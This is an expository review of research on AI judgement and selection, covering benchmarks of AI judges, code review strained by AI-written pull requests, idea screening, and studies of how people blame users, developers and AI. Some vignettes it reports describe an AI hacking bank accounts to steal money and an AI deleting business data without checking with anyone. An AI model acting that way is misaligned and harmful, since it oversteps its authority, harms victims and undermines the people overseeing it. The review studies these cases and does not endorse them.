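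In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs, without specifying how the new designs should look. Six image generators each produced one design per brief. A single AI model then scored the generated designs and the prizewinners on five qualities, without labels showing which were which. Only one generator, ArtArk, had a higher average overall score than the prizewinners, and all six scored lower than the prizewinners on creative originality.

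The project's code is in a repository under the name ArtArk-AI, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the test. The result also depends entirely on one model's judgement of design. If that model gives higher scores to a polished finish, generators that produce one will have an advantage. The comparison also sets the best of a year's professional entries against each generator's only attempt. A designer who asked for fifty posters and selected well might narrow the gap in originality, but Chen and colleagues designed their test to measure generators rather than the people choosing from their output.

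### What happened when people tried the ideas

The experts in these tests judged ideas on paper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked such judgements by having researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about a hundred hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results. Other reviewers had scored the same ideas on paper in an earlier study.

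| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | AI ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on paper, but the ranking reversed once people had tried them. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure that both studies used, though the final difference between AI and human ideas isn't significant when each idea counts once. The experiment therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but doesn't establish that those ideas were worse. Scores on paper mostly predicted scores after execution only weakly, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most on paper tended to excite them less afterwards.

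Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas, using their citation judge to provide the reward. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. Nobody has carried out those ideas, and the findings of Si and colleagues suggest waiting to judge them until somebody has. The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* were also predicting success rather than observing it, so the same caution applies to their judgements.

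Some tests use measured results as the standard. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took pairs of methods from public leaderboards, where researchers post scores on shared tasks, and asked models to predict which had performed better. A small model trained on over ten thousand pairs was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. The test leaves out ideas that never reached a leaderboard, many of which presumably failed.

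Mule and colleagues also trained a version that gave its reasons before answering, which was less accurate, at 71.35 per cent. Gong and colleagues saw a bigger drop in management, from 59.2 to 40.3 per cent. Tong's judge reasons before it answers and still does well, so reasoning first does not always lower accuracy. A hospital might still have to choose between a model that ranks rosters more accurately and one that gives reasons a nurse could challenge.

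In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model or a human expert proposed experiments on one of eight AI research tasks, a separate AI agent ran them, and the proposer studied the results before proposing the next one. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task, and models were scored against the best expert attempt. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing time to reach a result and a model took 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

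This is the best evidence that a model can choose better than experts, but the setting meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score. They also tested a series of choices, in which someone who starts with a poor experiment loses a few hours but learns something from it. The manager, however, posts one roster a month and can't try it out on the nurses first.

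### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Sample | What counted as right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 1,000 pairs of papers | More citations | Trained judge 82.7%, GPT-5.4 81.6% |
| Gong and colleagues | 120 management pitches | Tier of the journal | Trained model 59.2%, editors' vote 41.6%, other models 31.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Over 90,000 proposals | Resemblance to papers of 2026 | 18% of the human level on ideas |
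| Trehan and Chopra | 80 pairs of next steps | The authors' own recommendation | Models 45.0–67.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 250 pairs of works | Majority of three experts | 100% in three areas, 84–91% in visual design |
| Chen and colleagues | 403 design briefs | One AI model's scores for prizewinners | One generator of six ahead overall, none on originality |
| Mule and colleagues | 869 pairs of methods | Measured performance | Trained model 77.1%, GPT-5 61.1% |
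| Jaffe and Sherburn | 8 research tasks | Computing time to reach a score | Best model 2.3 times the best expert |

The table shows models beating experts in some rows and falling far behind them in others. The third column explains most of this apparent conflict. A model, like a human scientist, could be good at predicting which papers get cited and very good at planning experiments once it sees results, yet be unable to predict what researchers will do next.

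The percentages aren't comparable either, because a score of 60% is well above chance when a model has to choose correctly with the options shown in both orders, but only slightly above chance when it has to choose correctly just once.

Only two of these tests, Mule's and Jaffe and Sherburn's, use a standard independent of anyone's opinion, and they are the furthest from taste. Taste applies to questions that no agreed test settles, and a leaderboard is an agreed test. Researchers therefore have no way to measure taste itself, because a test scored by outcomes measures skill at forecasting or experiment, and one scored by opinions measures agreement with whoever gave them.

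### The name on the page

Even when researchers don't know which option is better, they can test the judge. Hume required critics to be free from prejudice, and researchers can check for prejudice by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the judgement changes.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write its own versions of thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Then 556 people read pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style.

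| What the labels showed | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No author | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| The true author | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| The authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Readers who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. The same passages did 13.7 percentage points better when readers thought a human had written them than when they knew GPT-4 had. Among the 13 AI models that took the same test, the difference was 34.3 points, so replacing the human judges with AI models would have made this bias worse.

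Some of the label's effect on human readers may be reasonable, because it named Queneau, and a reader who knows that he invented the exercise has some reason to expect his version to fit the style. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on AI models. For human readers, their results don't separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of human authorship.

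The blind review in *IdeaTaste* may have the same problem. Even with the names hidden, reviewers guessed that AI had written 86 per cent of the AI proposals, against 39 per cent of the human papers. Some of the 11-point gap in overall ratings could therefore be a penalty for sounding like AI.

All twelve of the ward's rosters come from the same model, so labelling them by source can't bias the choice between them. The label would matter if a head nurse added a roster of her own, unless someone first copied all thirteen into the same format to hide which was hers.

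### Is matching past approval the same as taste?

Critics could object that the trained judges have learned what people approved of in the past rather than what is good. Citations go to visible authors and fashionable topics as well as to good work. Gong and colleagues make this complaint about Tong's judge, and add that citations take years to accumulate and aren't available to a reviewer deciding on an idea. They use journal tiers instead, but concede that tiers are also a proxy and that a model trained on them may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms. Trehan and Chopra argue that both measures reflect prestige and networks more than quality.

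The objection is most serious for unusual options, because a record of approval contains little information about ideas unlike anything in it and mostly omits rejected work. A model trained on such a record could also shape the record that later models learn from. If journals used one to decide which papers to send to reviewers, the papers it favoured would make up the next decade's record.

The usual reply to the objection that models learn taste from past approval is that people do too. An editor learns what a good paper looks like by reading papers that other editors accepted, and a design student studies prizewinning work. If learning this way disqualifies a model from judging which option is better, it should also disqualify most experts.

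That reply works against anyone who thinks human taste has a purer source, but it doesn't show that the model has taste, because it would hold equally well if neither people nor the model had any. The 48 editors had spent years absorbing the record, yet they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. That should worry people who trust editors at least as much as it worries people who trust models.

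It also overlooks that people learn from their own experience as well as from the record. A head nurse who has worked rosters that other managers approved of knows from her own tiredness that some of them were bad, and a reader can find a prizewinning novel boring. Such experience can show people that an approved option was a mistake. The citation judge gets no such correction, because its training rewards it for agreeing with the record even where the record is wrong. But developers can train a model on results instead, as Mule and colleagues did, or on nurses' reports of how each month went. The objection therefore counts against particular ways of training a judge, and doesn't show that a machine can't become one.

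Hume himself relied on past approval. He pointed out that Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, still pleased them in Paris and London. This persuaded him because the approval had outlasted every change of government, religion and language, and so couldn't be due to fashion or to the author's friends. Citations of a paper published last year aren't evidence of such lasting approval. A harder test for the trained judges would use papers that leading journals rejected but scientists later relied on. If a judge favoured those papers using only what was known when the journals rejected them, matching the record couldn't explain its success.

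The manager can test her own ranking of the rosters, and the model's, before any nurse works a shift. A colleague could copy a good roster, add one fault to the copy, such as a nurse finishing a night shift and starting a day shift a few hours later, and put both versions among the options. If the manager or the model can't tell the faulty copy from the original, or ranks the rosters differently when they are shown in a different order, she has reason to trust that ranking less.

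## What happens in workplaces when output outruns review

Managers rarely test themselves with planted faults, so evidence from real work mostly comes from records kept for other purposes. Software companies keep the most detailed ones. A programmer submits changed code as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it and approve or reject it. If they approve it, the programmer can merge it into the product. The system logs every step.

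He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026, using a panel of 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output came close to the target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

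| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, as you would expect if the effort of reading sets the limit. Because the volume of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on about two-thirds more of them in total than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

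Some changes need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 over the same period, and it is hard to believe that larger changes needed comments only half as often.

Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones got about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. But human attention became scarcer for all code. The company coped by letting more changes skip human review, and the wait for a review with comments was still longer in 2026 than before the surge in code.

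The manager has to discard eleven of her twelve rosters, whereas these code reviewers accepted most of what they saw. A developer may have rejected four AI versions before submitting the fifth, but the company's records show only the fifth.

### What flat merge and revert rates prove

The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because it depends on the reviewers as well as the code. If reviewers approve changes without reading them, the rate stays high even when the code is bad.

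Reverts, which undo a change after it has gone in, are better evidence. They made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. But at the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Customers are affected by the number of faults, so they may be no better off when the percentage falls.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes more often. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature too. The authors were more active overall, with no clear sign of extra repairs.

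All this is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. Their measures miss outages, defects that nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to change in two years. On the ward, the equivalent of a revert would be withdrawing a roster in the middle of the month, and counting those withdrawals would probably miss a roster that slowly exhausts the newest nurses.

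The company would also see flat rates if human comments had never caught many serious faults, or if the AI reviewers now caught the same ones. In either case, it would have lost less than the table suggests. It might still have lost something that reverts don't measure, because programmers also learn how a system works by reviewing each other's changes.

### Whose work goes unread

Other software projects show the same drop in review, but its cause is easy to mistake. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. For those with a trace, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

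That gap disappears when weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from who submits AI code, not from how reviewers treat it. The heavily automated contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators" had the lowest rate, below 30 per cent. But only about half of their pull requests had a human review in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. They were already working with less review, and AI let them produce more code that way.

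*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For work done without AI, the pattern was reversed. This is worrying because a project would normally want to check strangers' code most closely, though it would matter less if the strangers were mostly fixing typos.

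Merge speed is an equally poor guide to how closely code is reviewed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, the opposite of what happened at He's company, and suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human code. He and colleagues compared each author with themselves and found no difference in the number of rounds.

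### Does screening explain the missing releases?

If people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, finished software should grow more slowly than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found such a gap among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects people worked on by 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent.

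The comparison of 180 with 30 is a little unfair, because about 34 points of the 180 come from agents that work unsupervised. These agents can't publish a release themselves, so the study reports no separate effect on releases for them. Without them, the comparison is roughly 140 to 30, which is still a large gap.

The figures for the other two kinds of tool show where the increase fades.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents supervised by the developer |
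|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Colleagues review a pull request only after somebody has opened it, and by then most of the increase has disappeared. For autocomplete, hardly any remains. Review by colleagues could explain part of the later fall from 65 to 20 per cent for supervised agents, but so could testing, or deciding that a feature isn't ready. Some of the earlier fall may come from developers checking their own code before they submit it, and some may only reflect that agents tend to write longer code for the same job.

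The number of releases also doesn't measure how much work a team produces. A team that publishes on the first of every month can put twice as much into each release without publishing more often.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity near zero means that the two are needed in almost fixed proportions, so extra code is of little use without extra human work. They obtained the figure by fitting a model with two adjustable numbers to the autocomplete column. The model assumes that human effort limits each later stage, so the 0.25 estimates how tight that bottleneck would have to be and is not evidence that it exists. Demirer and colleagues did not measure the time spent on review, and they call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

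A shortage of review doesn't have to limit output. Reviewers at He's company couldn't keep up either, yet merged pull requests doubled because the company let more of them through with less human reading. A workplace that runs short of review can slow down or review less, and you can't tell which it did by counting releases.

The second response may be happening in the app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Each month's new apps still received about the same number of ratings in total in their first three months, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users never found them. Either way, there is no sign that developers became choosier about what to publish as apps became easier to make.

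### Letting a model make the first cut

Companies that run idea contests pay experts to screen thousands of submissions and pass a few to the client. In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, Yang, Borah and colleagues used records of 74,436 ideas from 153 contests for major advertisers. They combined a language model's output with a statistical model trained on the experts' past ratings and the clients' final selections. The combination could have cut the experts' effort by 28.4 per cent.

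Yang and colleagues attribute only 3.8 per cent of the reduction directly to the language model, and the rest to weighting the experts' scores to better match what clients wanted. The platform could have gained much of the benefit by identifying which of its experts best predicted the clients' selections. Adding the language model made five experts in ten redundant, compared with three for the statistical model alone.

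The experts whom the model could replace most easily weren't necessarily the worst. That makes sense, because a model can copy any consistent judgement, good or bad. But a platform that dismissed its most predictable experts would lose the ratings it needs to retrain the model when tastes change. The standard throughout was what the client selected, and nobody checked whether the chosen ideas sold anything.

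In a field experiment by Lane and colleagues, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 live applications to a global health contest run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. People who received advice from GPT-4 rejected more entries than people working alone. On criteria that called for an opinion, people followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with written reasons, but the reasons made no clear difference on criteria with a checkable answer. Where the reasons did have an effect, they swayed the experts as much as the volunteers.

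*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), a working-paper version of the study, concludes that AI can standardise the objective part of such decisions but that human oversight remains indispensable for the subjective part. But the study found that fluent explanations swayed people most on the subjective criteria, so a contest that relies on human oversight there may be recording the model's assessments as human judgements.

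The US Air Force tried the same division of labour on battle plans in 2025, in a series of trials called DASH. Software proposed courses of action to officers in simulated conflicts. After the first trial, Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reported the service's claim that the software made decision-making seven times faster. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the second trial. According to the service, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced thirty times as many options as people working without it. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour.

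The software generated around 300 options for each problem. An officer who gave each one ten seconds would need fifty minutes, so in practice the software must also do most of the screening. Hallucinations were also an issue, as the headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates.

The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* also gives figures for quality in the third trial. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best systems were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable.

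These figures compare the best systems with typical human performance, which favours the software. The trial also counted viable options but didn't measure how well anyone chose among them. In a battle, what matters is whether the commander picks a viable plan. A team that thinks of four plans, two of them unworkable, may still recognise those two and choose a good one.

### Does judgement decide who gains?

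People who argue that AI makes judgement more valuable need evidence that people with better judgement get more out of the same tool, and for about six months they seemed to have it.

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, circulated "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in randomly ordered waves. The tool proposed new materials, and the scientists decided which to make and test. According to the paper, they discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, with the best scientists nearly doubling their output and the bottom third gaining little. The paper attributed this gap to judgement, saying that the best scientists could tell which suggestions were promising while the others wasted time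 on false leads.

The study had almost exactly what the argument needed, with options generated by a machine, a random rollout, and laboratory tests to show whether a selection had been good. Newspapers covered it, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly.

In January 2025 a computer scientist brought them doubts about the tool and the experiment. They couldn't resolve these doubts, so they went to MIT, which held a confidential review. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal considering it, and said that the author was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. None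 of the paper's numbers can be used, including those that sound plausible.

The argument has lost the only large field study that claimed to trace gains from AI to skill at choosing among the AI's suggestions. The idea may still be right, but the remaining evidence for it is much weaker.

The closest available evidence comes from an older, smaller study. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp for five months and gave the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well did about 15 to 20 per cent better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been struggling did about 8 to 10 per cent worse.

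In an early version of the paper, the explanation was that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. A later version found that neither the questions nor the answers explained the difference, and pointed to how owners selected from the advice and carried it out. That doesn't establish that better judgement was the cause, because the owner of a thriving shop may have chosen the same suggestion as a struggling owner but had the savings and staff to carry it out properly. The analysis was exploratory, and the adviser was a 2023 AI model.

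The evidence from programmers doesn't clearly support the argument. At He's company, the gain from adopting AI didn't differ significantly between junior, senior, staff and principal engineers. In the GitHub data, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217 per cent with supervised agents, and the most active by 62 per cent. But the least active had been making 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so the first group gained about one commit a week and the second about thirteen. These figures can support the claim that AI narrows gaps or the claim that it widens them, depending on whether one compares percentages or numbers of commits. Neither seniority nor activity measures judgement, and commits show how much people produced, not how well they selected.

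The disavowed paper is a reason for some caution about He's study, which also relies on private data from an unnamed company. The cases are very different, because He has five co-authors, at two universities and elsewhere, and they have published their analysis code. Still, nobody else can check the data, and someone should look for the same pattern at a second company before anyone treats the exact figures as typical.

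### What a workplace would have to record

Even sound data of this kind rarely separate judgement from other influences. Early adopters at He's company were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used an AI tool. It is therefore better to compare developers with their own past work than with each other, but better models, new review software and the boss's target all arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Records also show what people did but not why. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have judged it well, trusted its author, or wanted to finish work for the day.

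The biggest gap in the records is how the rejected options would have worked. Workplaces almost never try them, so the manager never learns how her other eleven rosters would have turned out.

A hospital could use a lottery to measure what a manager adds by choosing among acceptable rosters instead of picking one at random. In half of the months, chosen at random, each ward would post the roster its manager selected. In the other half, it would post one drawn at random from those she had found acceptable. The hospital would then compare sick days, shift swaps and errors, with the same model, rules and nurses in both halves. Nurses might reasonably object to working a randomly drawn roster when their manager had a better one available, so the hospital would need their agreement first.

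It would also take a long time. In the earlier bell-curve example, careful reading beat arbitrary picking by about half a standard deviation of roster quality. Suppose flu, holidays and other luck make monthly results vary twice as much as the rosters do. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 280 ward-months of careful reading and another 280 of arbitrary picking. The Yamanashi hospital, with its 19 wards, would need about two and a half years.

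## How people assign credit and blame

Measuring how well managers select rosters would take years, but researchers can find out within weeks whom people would blame for a bad roster. They write a short case, called a vignette, randomly vary a detail between readers, and ask each reader to rate those involved. The readers have nothing at stake and usually decide alone.

### Robin's blog post

Some of the people who proposed the credit–blame asymmetry have also tested it. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries to judge Robin, a fictional character who publishes a blog post. Robin writes the post by hand using information from the internet, generates it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or generates it with a model trained further on Robin's own past writing. The post is either useful to many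 people or full of harmful disinformation. In every version, Robin only skims it before publishing.

Each participant read one version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved. The table shows how the average rating changed, in points. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit: standard model instead of no AI | Credit: personal model instead of standard | Blame: standard model instead of no AI | Blame: personal model instead of standard |
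|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

(A programming error spoiled the versions without AI in Singapore. The Chinese difference in blame was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' experience of language models and attitudes to technology.)

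In every country and every version, Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This only weakly supports the asymmetry, because Earp and colleagues measured blame and credit on different scales and warn against comparing them directly. The gap also appeared when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

Comparing credit with credit and blame with blame is safer. In all three countries with complete data, using a standard model lowered Robin's credit and did not significantly lower the blame, as the theory predicts. In Britain, it significantly raised the blame. The American rise of 5.5 points would also have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. Standards for blame may therefore become stricter when people use AI, rather than stay the same as the theory says.

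Personal models largely removed the loss of credit. Robin got almost as much credit for a post from a personal model as for a handwritten one, and no country showed a significant difference between the two. Some participants explained that the model had drawn on Robin's own work. The two British studies in *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, with 774 participants, found that people gave an artist more credit for a painting when they read that the AI had been personalised to that artist. This suggests that nurses on the ward might credit the manager more for a generated roster if the model had learned from rosters she drew up herself.

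The study tests the asymmetry only for a careless user. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility", and many people would say the same of anybody who only skims a post before publishing it. Participants did not judge a case in which Robin checked every claim but missed one error. They also answered between July and September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and using it may seem more normal now.

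### Whether people blame the user, the developer or the AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much a user and an AI system were each to blame after the AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. Versions of the scenario differed in which decisions the user and the AI made.

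| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell sharply once the AI chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the person 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. Across the two versions, they blamed a human more than an AI for making the same decision and for giving the same instruction.

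Another experiment included the company that had developed the AI. People saw the developer as a major cause whether it had ignored the results of its security tests or skipped the tests. Including the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

The manager doesn't fit any of these versions exactly. She gave the model a harmless goal, as the user did in the second row, and the model produced the roster that overworks the newest nurses. But she saw that roster before posting it, whereas the user never saw the plan to hack the accounts. If people treat posting a roster as choosing what is in it, they should judge her more like the user in the first row. An experiment could test this by adding a version in which the user reads the AI's plan and clicks "approve".

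Studies differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado report that people blamed automated systems more than humans in some studies of driving, blamed a robot less than a human in a study of farming, and blamed machines and humans about equally in healthcare. When an institution is involved, people may blame it most. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, patients held the hospital most accountable for a misdiagnosis, then the radiologist, then the AI's developer.

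### When jurors can't blame the AI

An American jury can't assign a share of fault to an AI system, because the system isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated who receives the share of fault that jurors would otherwise give the AI. They gave 199 mock jurors two cases each and had them divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Then they told the jurors that the AI couldn't bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

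In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Whether they did so was only weakly related to whether they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel. One juror assigned the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first".

Three jurors happened to begin with identical figures for a case about a leaked manuscript and then revised them differently.

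| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror reassigned the AI's entire share of the fault to the deployer. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares by more than that proportion and reduced the deployer's share.

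Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that jurors assign some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 73 per cent of the relevant judgements if the deployer ought to take all of the AI's fault, and in 27 per cent if proportional increases don't count as leakage. The second measure is the better guide to how people reason, because the first counts jurors as shifting blame to the victim even when they keep everyone's relative share the same. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some jurors may simply have changed their minds, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

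On the ward, the patient would be the victim, the software company the deployer and the manager the user. By the stricter measure, the user took on extra fault in 16 of 95 judgements. This gives some support to the worry that the nearest human absorbs blame for a machine, but most of these jurors didn't reason that way. Discussions of that worry usually leave out extra fault assigned to the victim, which occurred in 13 of the 95 judgements.

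### Doctors who overrule the machine

A doctor who uses AI has to decide whether to accept its findings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, where the radiologist missed a bleed in the brain, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

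Telling people about the AI's mistakes made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

The order of the work also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly judged a scan normal although an AI had flagged it. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI, and others that the radiologist had first interpreted it alone and then looked again with the AI's result. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of the first group sided with the patient, compared with 53 per cent of the second.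 This gives the manager another reason to write down her own priorities before she sees the model's rosters, because people may judge her less harshly if something goes wrong.

In both brain-bleed experiments, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. Treatment decisions are often less clear. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of one of the doses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

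| What the AI advised and the doctor did | Dose given | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

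Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of the AI's support, because the doctor gives a non-standard dose in both. Members of the US public and German doctors rated that dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The German public made no clear distinction between the two cases.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that accepting and rejecting the AI's advice were statistically equivalent when it recommended the non-standard dose. But their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the US public, that is about 0.8 points, which is larger than any difference in the US public column. The interval for this comparison, −0.10 to 0.36, rules out a difference that large, but accepting the advice may still have had a small advantage. The study also uses a single case and data from 2023 and 2024, and every group rated every decision above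 the midpoint of the scale.

These studies suggest that a doctor worried about being sued has a reason to follow the AI, at least when it recommends standard care or finds something on a scan. A manager who asks a model to rank her twelve rosters could come under the same pressure. If she posts the top-ranked one and a nurse collapses, she can point to the ranking, but if she posts another, somebody will ask why she ignored the ranking. That could discourage her from using her own judgement when she disagrees with the model's ranking.

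### Does careful selection earn credit?

Robin published the only post the model produced. The manager might earn more credit than Robin because she generated twenty rosters and spent four hours reading the twelve that passed. A search found no experiments that vary how many options a user generated and how carefully they selected among them.

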